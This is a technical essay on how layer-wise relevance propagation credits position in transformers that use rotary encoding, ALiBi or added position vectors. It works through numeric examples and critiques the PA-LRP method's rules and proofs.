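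With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the rotated vectors are (−2.232, 0.134) and (−2, 1), and the two coordinates receive relevance of 4.464 and 0.134. With the query at position 2 and the key at position 0, the rotated vectors are (0.134, 2.232) and (1, 2), and the coordinates receive 0.134 and 4.464. The offset is still 2 and the total is still 4.598, but most of the relevance has moved from the first coordinate to the second. With the query at position 4 and the key at position 2, each coordinate receives 2.299.

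The next step takes this relevance back to the unrotated query. At position 5, the first rotated coordinate is

2 cos 150° − 1 sin 150° = −1.732 − 0.5 = −2.232

and the epsilon rule divides its 4.464 in proportion to these two terms. The second coordinate is 2 sin 150° + 1 cos 150° = 1 − 0.866 = 0.134, and the rule divides its relevance in the same way.

| Unrotated query | From the first rotated coordinate | From the second rotated coordinate | Relevance |
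|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 2 | 3.464 | 1.000 | 4.464 |
| q₂ = 1 | 1.000 | −0.866 | 0.134 |
| Sum | 4.464 | 0.134 | 4.598 |

At positions 2 and 0, the two middle columns swap places and the last column stays the same. The unrotated query again receives (4.464, 0.134). This holds for any two positions with the same offset, because the rotated coordinates in the denominators cancel, leaving

r(qᵢ) = qᵢ · [R(m)ᵀR(n)k]ᵢ = qᵢ · [R(n−m)k]ᵢ

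The relevance doesn't depend on the absolute positions, for the same reason that the score doesn't. Tracing the relevance to the key instead gives (0.134, 4.464) for every pair of positions with this offset.

The relevance of a single rotated coordinate thus depends on absolute position, while relevance passed back to the unrotated query does not. Anyone who ranks a head's coordinates by relevance should do so before the rotation, or sum the relevance of the two coordinates in each pair, since that sum depends only on the offset. With a nonzero ε, the invariance to absolute position is only approximate, because ε absorbs a larger share of a coordinate's relevance when the coordinate is close to zero after rotation.

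A rotation treated as a fixed matrix passes on all the relevance it receives, so conservation holds at this step. Bakish and colleagues' argument that existing LRP methods violate conservation by ignoring position encoding is therefore wrong for this case. A stronger objection is that position receives no relevance. Moving the key from offset 1 to offset 4 lowers the query's relevance from 4.964 to 0.598, along with the score, even though neither the query nor the key has changed. Conservation constrains only the total relevance, so it cannot determine whether position should receive some of it.

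### What the software does

Achtibat and colleagues released the LXT library with AttnLRP. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2, which all use rotary encoding, among the supported models. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental and notes that its attributions skew toward the first token, but does not explain why.

LXT's documentation does not mention the rotary operation, but it states that users must replace every operation whose gradient is not already a relevance rule. The rotation is linear, and gradient times input gives the epsilon rule for any linear operation, so the rotation needs no replacement under this principle. LXT's recommended version uses gradient times input, so if it leaves the rotation's gradient unchanged, it reproduces the calculation above and assigns all the relevance to content.

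An older version of LXT, which the developers no longer maintain, computes each rule explicitly. According to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, its modified LLaMA code replaces all PyTorch operations with LRP-compatible ones. Programs usually compute the rotation with elementwise multiplications. If the library applied the uniform rule to those multiplications, half of the query's relevance would go to the tables of cosines and sines. In the running example, the content of the query would receive 2.299 instead of 4.598, and the rest would be lost unless someone collected it from the tables. Bakish and colleagues' claim that relevance is lost would be correct for such an implementation.

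Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe DynamicLRP, which uses rules for 47 elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, rather than rules for each type of layer. The program applies these rules to the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. They tested it on 15 architectures and report that the rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 recorded operations.

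The description of DynamicLRP does not discuss rotary encoding. DynamicLRP would treat the rotation as separate multiplications and additions, and its rule for addition differs from the epsilon rule. For c = a + b, it divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b, so each gets a share between zero and one. When a and b have opposite signs, the epsilon rule instead gives one of them more than the whole and the other a negative share.

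This difference affects the rotation. Suppose that the multiplications by cosines and sines pass all their relevance to the query, so that only the rule for addition differs:

| Positions of query and key | Rotated query | Unrotated query, epsilon rule | Unrotated query, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | (4.464, 0.134) | (4.464, 0.134) | (3.536, 1.062) |
| 4 and 2 | (2.299, 2.299) | (4.464, 0.134) | (3.016, 1.582) |
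| 2 and 0 | (0.134, 4.464) | (4.464, 0.134) | (3.536, 1.062) |

Each pair of numbers adds up to 4.598, so both rules conserve relevance. But with absolute values, the unrotated query's relevance changes between positions 5 and 4 although the offset is the same. Shifting a whole text by one place could therefore change a head's attribution even though its scores stay the same. Lee and Millan Arias report good results on other models, including RoBERTa and Flan-T5, but those models do not use rotary encoding.

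### Testing the product and softmax rules

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both LRP methods with leave-one-out scores. The leave-one-out score of an input is the drop in the model's output when that input is removed. Computing these scores is slow because each input requires a separate run of the model, but the scores depend only on the function that the model computes, so two programs that compute the same function in different ways always get the same scores. This property is called implementation invariance, and the paper proves that the uniform rule lacks it.

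Their proof uses the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives a relevance of 12, and the other 12 goes to the intermediate result, which is split equally between the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each. Every factor has a leave-one-out score of 24 in both programs, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

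You and colleagues then built two small attention networks without a softmax. Without it, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same attention output. The networks shared their weights, differed only in the order of multiplication, and classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's relevances for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients is a method that averages slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its relevances agreed perfectly between the networks but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

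For the softmax, they compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They removed each token by masking attention to it, so the other tokens kept their positions. The correlation column gives the average correlation with leave-one-out scores, and the perturbation column gives the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. Higher is better in both columns.

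| Dataset and method | Correlation | Perturbation test |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on the short texts of SST, but barely better on the longer reviews of IMDB. When You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP, the largest gains came in the middle and later layers, peaking around layers 6 and 10 on SST. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They suggest that it spreads relevance evenly when attention is flat, and that the effect of removing a token can't be predicted from a slope.

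The experiment doesn't isolate the softmax, however. CP-LRP skips the softmax, but it also gives the values all the relevance instead of half, and either change could have produced the gain. Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. On both datasets, ranking tokens by leave-one-out scores did worse in the perturbation test than ranking them by either LRP method. One likely reason is redundancy. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either alone may change little, so both get low scores. BERT also uses learned position vectors, so the experiment doesn't test either method with rotary encoding.

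The proof about products bears on the rotation because the attention score multiplies a query, a rotation and a key. Suppose a method treats the rotation as a separate factor and applies the uniform rule to the running example. If the program rotates the query and key separately, each rotated vector receives half of the 4.598, and half of that goes to its rotation, so position receives 2.299 in total. If the program instead computes the same score as q · R(n−m)k, there is only one rotation, and position receives 1.150. If the method treats the rotation as a fixed matrix, the unrotated query receives the same relevance in both programs.

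## Why is an added position vector easier to credit than a rotation?

With an additive encoding, the first layer receives z = E + P, and the epsilon rule already covers sums. Leaving out the small constant, it divides the relevance of z between the token embedding and the position vector in proportion to their values:

r(E) = E / (E + P) · r(z),  r(P) = P / (E + P) · r(z)

The rule treats each component of the vectors separately. If a component has E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 8, then E receives 6 and P receives 2. Adding up P's shares over all components gives the relevance of the token's position.

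The order of the additions doesn't affect how relevance is divided. Some models add a third vector that marks which of two sentences a token belongs to. If its value is 4 and the other two values are 3 and 1, the sum is 8, and a relevance of 8 divides into 3, 1 and 4 whichever two vectors the program adds first.

The shares can look odd when E and P have opposite signs. If E = 3 and P = −1, the sum is 2, and a relevance of 8 divides into 12 and −4. If P is −2.9 instead, E and P nearly cancel, and the shares grow to 240 and −232. The split is still well defined, but a small change in either vector can change it greatly.

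### Positional relevance in image models

Bakish and colleagues start from this split. Their Lemma 3.1 states that in a model with position vectors at the input, ignoring the relevance of those vectors violates conservation. The relevance of all the vectors z adds up to the total in the later layers, and each r(z) is r(E) + r(P), so the embeddings alone fall short of the total, by 2 out of 8 in the example. The lemma needs one small qualification, since the embeddings would still add up to the total if the positional relevances summed to zero.

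Measurements in DeiT, a family of image models, show how much relevance is lost in practice. DeiT cuts a picture into patches, treats the patches as tokens and adds a learned position vector to each. Position received 16.75% of the total relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. These shares are substantial but show no clear trend with model size.

The lemma applies to a method that splits r(z) and then discards the part belonging to P. A method that stops at z and assigns the full relevance of 8 to the token still conserves relevance, but it can't show how much of the 8 came from the word and how much from its position.

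Even the discarded relevance need not be treated as lost. Achtibat and colleagues follow the original LRP work in treating a bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, and they count the relevance it absorbs as preserved. A position vector resembles a bias that varies with the place in the text, so the same method could apply to it. The DeiT measurements are more informative than the lemma because they quantify something that ordinary heatmaps leave out.

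### ALiBi: a position term in the score

Attention with linear biases, or ALiBi, leaves the input alone and lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For a key at or before the query, the new score is

s′ₘₙ = sₘₙ − λ(m − n)

where sₘₙ is the score without position and λ is a slope, usually fixed before training. Heads can have different slopes, which lets some of them concentrate on nearby tokens while others look farther back.

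Suppose the score without position is 4, the slope is 0.5 and the offset is 2. The new score is 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. If its relevance is also 3, the epsilon rule gives 4 to the content and −1 to the position term. The position term's share is negative because the distance lowered the score by 1.

ALiBi falls between position vectors and RoPE. It adds a position term to the attention score, so the epsilon rule can assign that term a share of the relevance. But the term belongs to a pair of tokens, and ALiBi adds it again in every attention layer.

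### What changes with a rotation

RoPE adds no position vector, so the epsilon rule has no separate position term to assign relevance to. To credit position, we must first decide what the positional input is. It could be the cosines and sines, the whole matrix R(m), the angle mθ or the position number m, and these choices lead to different attributions.

Position is harder to credit in RoPE mainly because RoPE encodes it by multiplication, and less because there is no position vector. In an additive model, the attention score expands into a sum that includes a purely positional term. In the formula Gu and colleagues give for RoPE, a factor that depends on the offset multiplies every term, so no separate positional term remains to receive relevance.

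The mixing is easiest to see when the score is written with cosines. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) point out that the angles from content and position are added inside a single cosine. In the running example, the score at offset 2 is 5 cos(36.87° − 60°) = 4.598. Two vectors of the same lengths that start out −23.13 degrees apart would get the same score at offset 0, so you can't tell from the score alone how much of the angle came from content.

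Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether this mixing hampers a model. Their task gives the model a string, one character from the string and a shift, and asks for the character that many places to the left or right of it. A transformer with RoPE averaged 11.16% accuracy over three training runs, while one with their alternative, PoPE, averaged 94.82%.

PoPE turns each component of the query and key into a nonnegative length, with an angle that depends only on position and a learned constant for each frequency. Each term of the score is then a content factor times a position factor. On ordinary web text the advantage was much smaller, and the perplexity of a 774-million-parameter model fell from 15.85 to 15.45.

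Gu and colleagues found that RoPE did best at classifying the distance between two trigger words. This seems to conflict with the result, but their task doesn't require the model to find a character and then move a stated distance from it. PoPE would remove only part of the difficulty of attribution, because it separates the two factors but leaves open how to divide their product between them.

The effect of a rotation also can't be assigned to either token alone, because the two positions affect the score only through their offset. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, moving the key back to position 2 lowers the score from 4.598 to 3. Moving the query forward to position 6 instead has the same effect, so there is no basis in the score for crediting one token's position over the other's.

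A key's position can also raise its score with one query and lower its score with another. Suppose the query vector at position 5 also occurs at position 7. Without rotation, both queries would score 4 with the key at position 3. Rotation raises the first score to 4.598 and lowers the second to 0.598. The effect of the key's position therefore has to be reported separately for each query that attends to it.

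Finally, all of this recurs in every layer and head. In an additive model, relevance from the whole network comes together in z and is split between E and P only once. A RoPE model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads in which position could receive relevance. Someone has to decide how to combine these amounts, which may have opposite signs. Bakish and colleagues define a separate positional input for every token in every layer, so that one layer's positional relevance doesn't obscure another's.

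Content is also hard to separate from position after the first layer, because the vectors that enter a head already depend on the attention weights of earlier layers, which depend on position. When a rule assigns relevance to the content of a query in layer 20, some of that content is there only because earlier heads attended to particular positions.

### Five ways to divide one score

Reasonable rules can give very different attributions for the score of 4.598 from the running example. The calculations here and in the rest of the section are ours, except for the experiments credited to others. As before, the relevance of the score equals its value, and we trace it back no further than the queries, keys and rotations.

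The simplest rule treats the rotation as a constant and assigns no relevance to position. Another rule compares the score with its value without rotation. The unrotated score is 4, so position receives the difference of 0.598, or 13% of the rotated score.

The other three rules use AttnLRP's uniform rule. As calculated earlier, position receives 25% of the relevance if the program rotates only the key, by the offset, and 50% if it rotates the query and the key separately. If the query, rotation and key count as three factors of one product, each receives a third.

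| How position is credited | Offset 0, score 4 | Offset 2, score 4.598 | Offset 4, score 0.598 | Share at offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation as a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Difference from no rotation | 0 | 0.598 | −3.402 | 13% |
| Key rotated by the offset, products halved | 1 | 1.150 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Query, rotation and key in equal thirds | 1.333 | 1.533 | 0.199 | 33% |
| Query and key both rotated, products halved | 2 | 2.299 | 0.299 | 50% |

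Relevance is conserved in every row because content is assigned whatever remains of the score after position's share. At offset 4, for example, the difference from no rotation assigns −3.402 to position and 4 to content, which add up to the score of 0.598.

The hard part is therefore deciding how much relevance to give position, rather than conserving relevance. The theory of Bakish and colleagues supports this. Lemma 3.1 covers only models that add position at the input. To prove that the new rules conserve relevance in models with RoPE, they first assume that the standard rules, which credit only content, also conserve it.

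The column for offset 0 is evidence against the equal splits. At offset 0, the two tokens' rotations cancel, so the score is the same as without position encoding, yet the equal splits still assign position between a quarter and a half of the relevance. The uniform rule also assigns R(0), the rotation at position 0, as much relevance as any other rotation, although R(0) leaves the vectors unchanged.

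This happens because the Shapley calculation that Achtibat and colleagues use to justify the uniform rule starts every factor at zero. Zero is a natural way to represent the absence of a number in a product, but replacing a rotation with a matrix of zeros erases the query or key along with its position. R(0), the rotation that leaves vectors unchanged, would better represent the absence of position.

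Position receives far less credit when the same Shapley calculation uses R(0) as the baseline. The calculation switches on three factors, the query, the key and the rotation by the offset, in every possible order. The rotation changes the score only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders. It then adds 0.598, so its average contribution is 0.199, or about 4% of the score. At offset 0, its contribution would be zero.

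The baseline R(0) represents two tokens in the same position, but it would also be sensible to compare the actual offset with a typical one. In the running example, the scores repeat every 12 positions and average zero over a full cycle. If that average is the baseline, position accounts for the entire score of 4.598.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found the same problem with image classifiers in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps when they changed the reference input where its path starts. They describe the reference as a setting the user must choose, since the method does not determine it.

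### The same function in different programs

The uniform rule gives shares of 25%, 33% and 50% for three ways of writing the same function. The rotated score is therefore another example of the rule's lack of implementation invariance, which You and colleagues proved using a product of three numbers.

Rotations are even harder to credit because a program can break them into steps. Turning a query by 150 degrees is the same as turning it by 30 degrees five times. Suppose a program rotates the query at position 5 in five steps and the key at position 3 in three, and the uniform rule halves the relevance at every step. The query's half of the score shrinks from 2.299 to 0.072, and the key's half shrinks to 0.287. Position receives the remaining 4.239, or 92%. If the same program rotates a query at position 2 and a key at position 0, position receives only 37.5%, although the score is the same.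 Nobody would write RoPE this way, but doing so would not change the model's predictions.

You et al. suggest rewriting attention in a standard form before applying any rules. Researchers have done something similar in image networks by merging batch normalization, a rescaling step, with the layer before it. A standard form for RoPE would make results from different programs comparable.

Choosing a standard form for the attention score would settle how much credit each word gets by convention, without showing that the split was correct. Two equally simple forms of the same score are q · R(n−m)k, which rotates the key, and R(m−n)q · k, which rotates the query. Position receives 25% of the credit in both. The query receives 50% and the key 25% in the first form, and these shares are swapped in the second.

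Treating the rotation as a constant avoids the problem, and so does comparing the result with and without the rotation. Each method gives the same answer however the program arranges the multiplications. An additive encoding also avoids the problem, because regrouping the terms of a sum doesn't change their shares.

### Where the counting starts

Slopes also depend only on the function, so one might try gradient times input with the position numbers m and n as inputs. In the running example, the slope of the score with respect to the query's position is

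5 · (π/6) · sin(36.87° − 60°) = −1.028

per position. The factor π/6 is 30 degrees in radians. Since moving the key forward shortens the offset, its slope is the same with the opposite sign, 1.028. Multiplying each slope by the position number gives:

| Positions of query and key | Relevance of the query's position | Relevance of the key's position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | −5.142 | 3.085 | −2.057 |
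| 2 and 0 | −2.057 | 0 | −2.057 |
| 1002 and 1000 | −1030.458 | 1028.401 | −2.057 |

The score is 4.598 in every row. Shifting the whole text doesn't change what the head computes, but it can make the relevance of a position vanish or grow past a thousand. Even numbering positions from 0 instead of 1 changes the relevance.

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of failure with handwritten digits. They trained a small network on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy and adjusted its first-layer biases to work on the same images with every pixel lowered by 1. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient times input and LRP produced different heatmaps for them because both methods multiply by the input value.

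For example, a single neuron with a weight of 2, an input of 1 and no bias outputs 2, and gradient times input assigns all of that output to the input. If the input is 0 and the bias is 2, the output and gradient are the same, but the method assigns nothing to the input.

Kindermans and colleagues propose a requirement called input invariance: if a change to the input doesn't affect the model, it shouldn't affect the attribution. Integrated gradients met this requirement for the uniform shift when they used a black image as the reference, because the black image shifted with the data. When the researchers instead added a checkered pattern to every image, integrated gradients failed with every reference they tried. PatternAttribution, another method they tested, passed both tests because it takes its reference from the variation in the data.

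For RoPE, the sum in the last column of the table doesn't depend on where the counting starts. It equals the offset times the slope for the offset, which is the relevance of the offset treated as a single input. This solves the origin problem but no longer gives the two positions separate relevances.

The number −2.057 is still hard to interpret because it is negative, whereas the difference from no rotation is positive, 0.598. The signs differ because the score is highest near offset 1. At offset 2, one further step would lower the score, even though the first two steps together raised it. Adding up the slopes from offset 0 to offset 2, as integrated gradients would, gives 0.598 again.

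ALiBi also has an origin problem if its position term is divided between the two tokens. Bakish and colleagues do this by treating m − n as the sum of m and −n and applying the epsilon rule. In the ALiBi example, the position term had a relevance of −1. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the rule gives −2.5 to the query's position and 1.5 to the key's. At positions 2 and 0, it gives −1 and 0. Their printed formula also omits the minus sign on the key's share, so taken literally it gives −2.5 and −1.5 in the first case, which add up to −4 instead of −1.

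Even the undivided term in ALiBi is partly arbitrary. The penalty −λ(m − n) equals λn − λm, and −λm is the same for every key that a given query attends to, so it doesn't affect the softmax. A program could therefore add λn alone and get the same attention weights. For the pair at positions 5 and 3, the position term would then be 1.5 instead of −1, and position would seem to have raised the score.

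Additive encodings have a milder form of the same weakness. Adding a constant vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves each sum z unchanged. In the first example, a shift of 1 turns E = 3 and P = 1 into E = 4 and P = 0, so the whole relevance of 8 goes to the embedding. A shift of −3 would send all of it to the position vector. The DeiT shares therefore depend partly on how training happened to divide a constant between the two sets of vectors.

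Adding the same constant to every position vector leaves the differences between them unchanged, so moving a token from position 1 to position 3 still changes its input by P(3) − P(1). With RoPE, the effect of the same move depends on the words involved.

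## How does position-aware relevance propagation credit the rotation?

Position-aware layer-wise relevance propagation (PA-LRP) treats the rotation matrix as an input and gives it half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key. Bakish and colleagues built the method on AttnLRP's rules, and it needs no change to the transformer. The equations and proofs examined here come from their June 2025 preprint. The abstract of the NeurIPS version makes the same main claims, but the final paper may have corrected some of the errors described below.

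### A positional input for every token and layer

Earlier LRP methods for transformers take the token embeddings as the inputs. PA-LRP pairs the embedding of the token at position m with one positional input for each of the model's L layers:

(E(m); P(m, 1), P(m, 2), …, P(m, L))

Each P(m, l) is a relevance sink, a variable defined to collect the relevance credited to position. A model with 32 layers has 32 sinks per token. Models that add position vectors before the first layer need only one sink per token.

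With RoPE, the sink is the matrix R(m), flattened into a single row. For a head whose queries have 128 components, the row has 16,384 entries, at most 256 of them nonzero. The entries are the same in every layer because the angles depend only on position, but each layer's copy receives its own relevance.

### From the attention score to the rotation

Write q̃ₘ = R(m)qₘ and k̃ₘ = R(m)kₘ for the rotated query and key of the token at position m. AttnLRP already takes relevance from the attention scores back to these two vectors. PA-LRP then applies AttnLRP's rule for matrix products to each multiplication by R(m) and adds the results:

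r(R(m)) = ½ r(q̃ₘ) + ½ r(k̃ₘ)

Both terms belong to the same token. The first comes from the token's attention to other tokens, and the second from their attention to it.

In the running example, with the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, R(5) and R(3) each receive a quarter of the score's relevance, or 1.150.

The rule for the rotation works only with methods that send relevance through the attention scores, so it can't extend the method of Ali and colleagues, which holds the attention weights constant. The rule for added position vectors doesn't have this restriction. Either rule takes about as long to compute as a single backward pass.

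Like the equal splits compared earlier, the rule does not depend on the angle of the rotation. A sink therefore measures how much relevance passed through a token's queries and keys in one layer, but it is a poor measure of how much the rotation changed the scores.

Positional relevance also stays with the token where the sink collected it, while content relevance continues down through the lower layers. Suppose a head in layer 20 attends to a full stop because the vector there contains information about the preceding sentence. The content relevance of the full stop's key can travel back to the words of that sentence, but the positional relevance remains on the full stop. Some of the difference between maps of positional and content relevance may therefore come from this difference in propagation rather than from position.

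### Keeping only the positive parts

The last step turns all of this into one number per token. With x⁺ standing for x if it is positive and zero otherwise, the relevance of the token at position m is

Σ r(E(m))⁺ + Σₗ Σ r(P(m, l))⁺

where the sums without an index run over the components of the embedding and of each sink. Bakish and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to stop negative contributions in the final layers from canceling positional relevance elsewhere.

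Suppose a token's embedding has three components with relevances of 3, −2 and 1, and its sinks in two layers have relevances of 2 and −3. The plain sum is 1, but PA-LRP adds only the positive values, giving the token 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The final scores therefore don't add up to the output, even if every earlier step conserves relevance.

Dropping negative values also makes the result depend on absolute position. The same query and key vectors have a score of 0.598 at an offset of 4. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 1, the two rotated coordinates contribute 0.299 each. At positions 6 and 2, they contribute 2.464 and −1.866, which have the same sum but include a negative value that would be dropped.

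The two rotations together receive half of each contribution. Their share is 0.299 at positions 5 and 1. At positions 6 and 2, it is 1.232 after negative values are removed, more than twice the relevance of the whole score. Moving both words by one position therefore roughly quadruples the positional relevance without changing the attention score. The effect could be smaller in a real head, where each token's relevance combines contributions from many scores before negative values are removed. Adding the contributions of the two coordinates in each pair before that step would eliminate the effect, because their sum depends only on the offset.

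The preprint is also unclear about what counts as a component of a sink. R(m) is a matrix, but the right side of the rule for r(R(m)) is a vector with one number per rotated coordinate. If AttnLRP's product rule is applied to each entry of the matrix instead, the four entries of R(5) in the running example receive 0.866, 0.250, 0.250 and −0.217. These still add up to about 1.15, but the positive ones alone add up to 1.37.

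### The rule for ALiBi

In a model with ALiBi, the score is s′ₘₙ = sₘₙ − λ(m − n), and the epsilon rule gives the position term

r(position term) = [−λ(m − n) / s′ₘₙ] · r(s′ₘₙ)

Bakish and colleagues then divide this between the two positions. Their printed formula, which lacks a minus sign, gives the query's position a share of m/(m − n) and the key's position n/(m − n).

These shares add up to (m + n)/(m − n), which is 1 only when n = 0. If the key's share is −n/(m − n) instead, the total is 1 for every pair of different positions. When a token attends to itself, the position term is zero, so there is nothing to divide.

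The sign matters once PA-LRP drops negative values. Suppose the score without position is 4, the slope is 0.5, and the tokens are neighbors at positions 1000 and 999. The position term is −0.5, and we again set the score's relevance equal to its value. With the corrected shares, the query's position receives −500 and the key's position receives 499.5. If nothing else cancels the positive share, it far exceeds the content's relevance of 4. With the printed shares, position receives no relevance because both numbers are negative and are dropped.

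These enormous values come from the origin problem described earlier, and keeping the relevance of the position term whole would avoid them. The preprint doesn't test the rule with ALiBi.

### Does crediting the rotation conserve relevance?

Lemma 3.2 of the preprint states that PA-LRP conserves relevance in models that encode position inside attention, which include models with RoPE. The printed proof does not establish this. It first assumes that the standard rules conserve relevance, so that the total relevance of the embeddings equals that of the output:

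r(output) = r(E)

It then sets out to prove that the output's relevance equals the embeddings' relevance plus everything in the sinks:

r(output) = r(E) + Σₗ r(P(l))

Here P(l) stands for all the sinks in layer l. If r(E) is the same quantity in both equations, subtracting one from the other gives Σₗ r(P(l)) = 0. Positional relevance would then have to sum to zero across the model, and none of the rules ensures this.

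The proof works if r(E) means the relevance of the embeddings before position receives any in the first equation, and the relevance that remains afterward in the second. The recursion in the proof fits this reading because it sets the relevance above each layer equal to the relevance below it plus the relevance in that layer's sinks. For example, if the output of a two-layer model has a relevance of 10, and the upper layer's sinks receive 2 and the lower layer's sinks receive 1, then 7 reaches the embeddings, and 7 + 2 + 1 = 10.

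This requires the content to give up whatever the rotation receives. The running example shows the difference:

| Relevance of | Content gives up half | Content keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unrotated query | 1.150 | 2.299 |
| Unrotated key | 1.150 | 2.299 |
| R(5) | 1.150 | 1.150 |
| R(3) | 1.150 | 1.150 |
| Total | 4.598 | 6.897 |

In the last column, PA-LRP counts half of the score's relevance twice.

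The preprint supports two readings of how relevance is split between the content and the rotation. Its description of the method assigns relevance to content by the same rules as AttnLRP, which suggests that content keeps all of the relevance. But its proof applies the uniform rule to every product of two tensors, including the product with R(m), which would leave content with half.

AttnLRP's software, LXT, could produce either column. For an elementwise product, it uses the uniform rule when both factors are variables and passes all the relevance to the variable when the other factor is a constant. RoPE's cosines and sines would normally be constants, so a programmer would have to treat them as variables to get the first column. The faster version of LXT halves the gradient once, where the query is multiplied by the key, so a version of PA-LRP that conserves relevance needs a second halving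 at the rotation.

Which version the released PA-LRP code uses is not clear from the description alone. This can be checked by comparing the relevance of a rotated query with the total relevance passed to R(m) and the unrotated query, before any negative values are dropped. The total equals the rotated query's relevance if the code halves the relevance sent along the content path, and is one and a half times as large if it doesn't.

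The proof contains a second, harmless error. Bakish and colleagues write that the queries, keys, values and rotations receive equal relevance, but repeated halving gives unequal shares. If we leave out the softmax, the values receive half of the relevance, and the rotated query and rotated key receive a quarter each. Each quarter is then split equally between the rotation and the unrotated vector, so the unrotated query, the unrotated key and the two rotations receive an eighth each. The shares still add up to one.

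Even the repaired proof does not establish the full lemma, because it assumes that the standard rules conserve relevance. That assumption fails for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule can lose most of the relevance that enters it. At most, the argument shows that relevance can be divided between a rotation and a query without loss, provided that the negative values remain in the sum.

### Are the existing rules unfaithful?

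Lemma 3.3 states that current LRP rules have low faithfulness in models that encode position inside attention. The evidence is a single worked example, which uses ALiBi instead of RoPE.

The model has one causal attention layer without a softmax, and its input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The query and key weights are zero, so the scores contain only the position term. The value weights are also zero and the value bias is b, so each value equals b whatever the input. The position term has a slope of 1, with the opposite sign to ALiBi's usual penalty, so greater distance raises the score. The second token gives the first a weight of 1 and itself a weight of 0, so the output at position 2 is 1·b + 0·b = b.

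Existing rules assign zero relevance to both tokens. Some of the output's relevance goes to the values, where the bias absorbs all of it because the weights are zero. The rest goes to the attention weights and then to the queries and keys, where the weights are also zero. Bakish and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because it gives both tokens the same importance even though the output depends on position.

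However, zero is the right answer if the question is which input values mattered, because you can replace x₁ and x₂ with any other numbers and the output will still be b. A test that overwrites tokens would therefore give the same result as the existing rules. A test that blocks attention would give a different result, because blocking attention to the first token reduces the output to zero, while blocking attention to the second changes nothing.

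PA-LRP does poorly on this second test, at least with the printed rules. Suppose b is positive and the uniform rule sends half of the output's relevance, b/2, to the weight of 1. That half goes to the position term, and the value's bias absorbs the other half. The ALiBi rule then gives b to the second token's position and, with the corrected sign, −b/2 to the first token's position. After PA-LRP drops the negative value, all the remaining relevance is on the second token. With the sign as printed, the first token receives b/2, still only half as much as the second. Bakish and colleagues observe only that their method keeps relevance that would otherwise vanish, and do not work out which token receives it.

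Adding a softmax removes the problem. The scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731b + 0.269b = b. Any weights that sum to one would give the same output, because the two values are equal. Position therefore has no effect on the output, so zero relevance for both tokens is correct even if position counts as an input.

The example also can't be applied to RoPE unchanged. A query or key of zero stays zero after rotation, so every score is zero whatever the tokens' positions. For RoPE to affect the output, the queries and keys must be nonzero. With a softmax, the values must also differ between tokens, and values that depend on the tokens can carry relevance back to them.

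Existing rules reflect position in some such cases. In the earlier example with two copies of a word, the rule of Ali and colleagues gives nearly all the relevance to the nearer copy, which contributed most. Lemma 3.3 therefore does not settle whether existing rules are unfaithful for RoPE, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Should position count as an input?

Bakish and colleagues argue that relevance propagation should credit position because a transformer needs each word's position as much as the word itself. If a model responds differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the words alone can't explain why. In images, they expect position to matter for things that usually appear in certain surroundings, such as boats on water and airplanes in the sky. They also expect RoPE's relative positions to matter for objects that span several patches and for relations between words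 in a sentence.

Consistency between models is another reason to count position. Some models add a position vector to each word's embedding at the input, and few people would object to giving that vector relevance. RoPE supplies the same kind of information by a different operation. It would be odd if replacing the addition with a rotation were enough to remove position from the explanation.

The opposing view is that position is a fixed part of the computation and only the tokens need explaining. A rotated query is R(m)W_Q xₘ, and we can multiply R(m) by W_Q in advance to get one weight matrix for each position. LRP assigns no relevance to W_Q because its weights are the same for every text. At a given position, R(m) is also the same for every text, since the third token always turns by the same angles. Anyone who assigns relevance to R(m) but not to W_Q has to explain how they differ.

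It is reasonable to treat R(m) differently from W_Q, because W_Q is the same for every token while R(m) depends on the token's position. If two words trade places, the rotation applied to each changes but W_Q does not. Word order is a property of the text, and the model receives it through the rotation.

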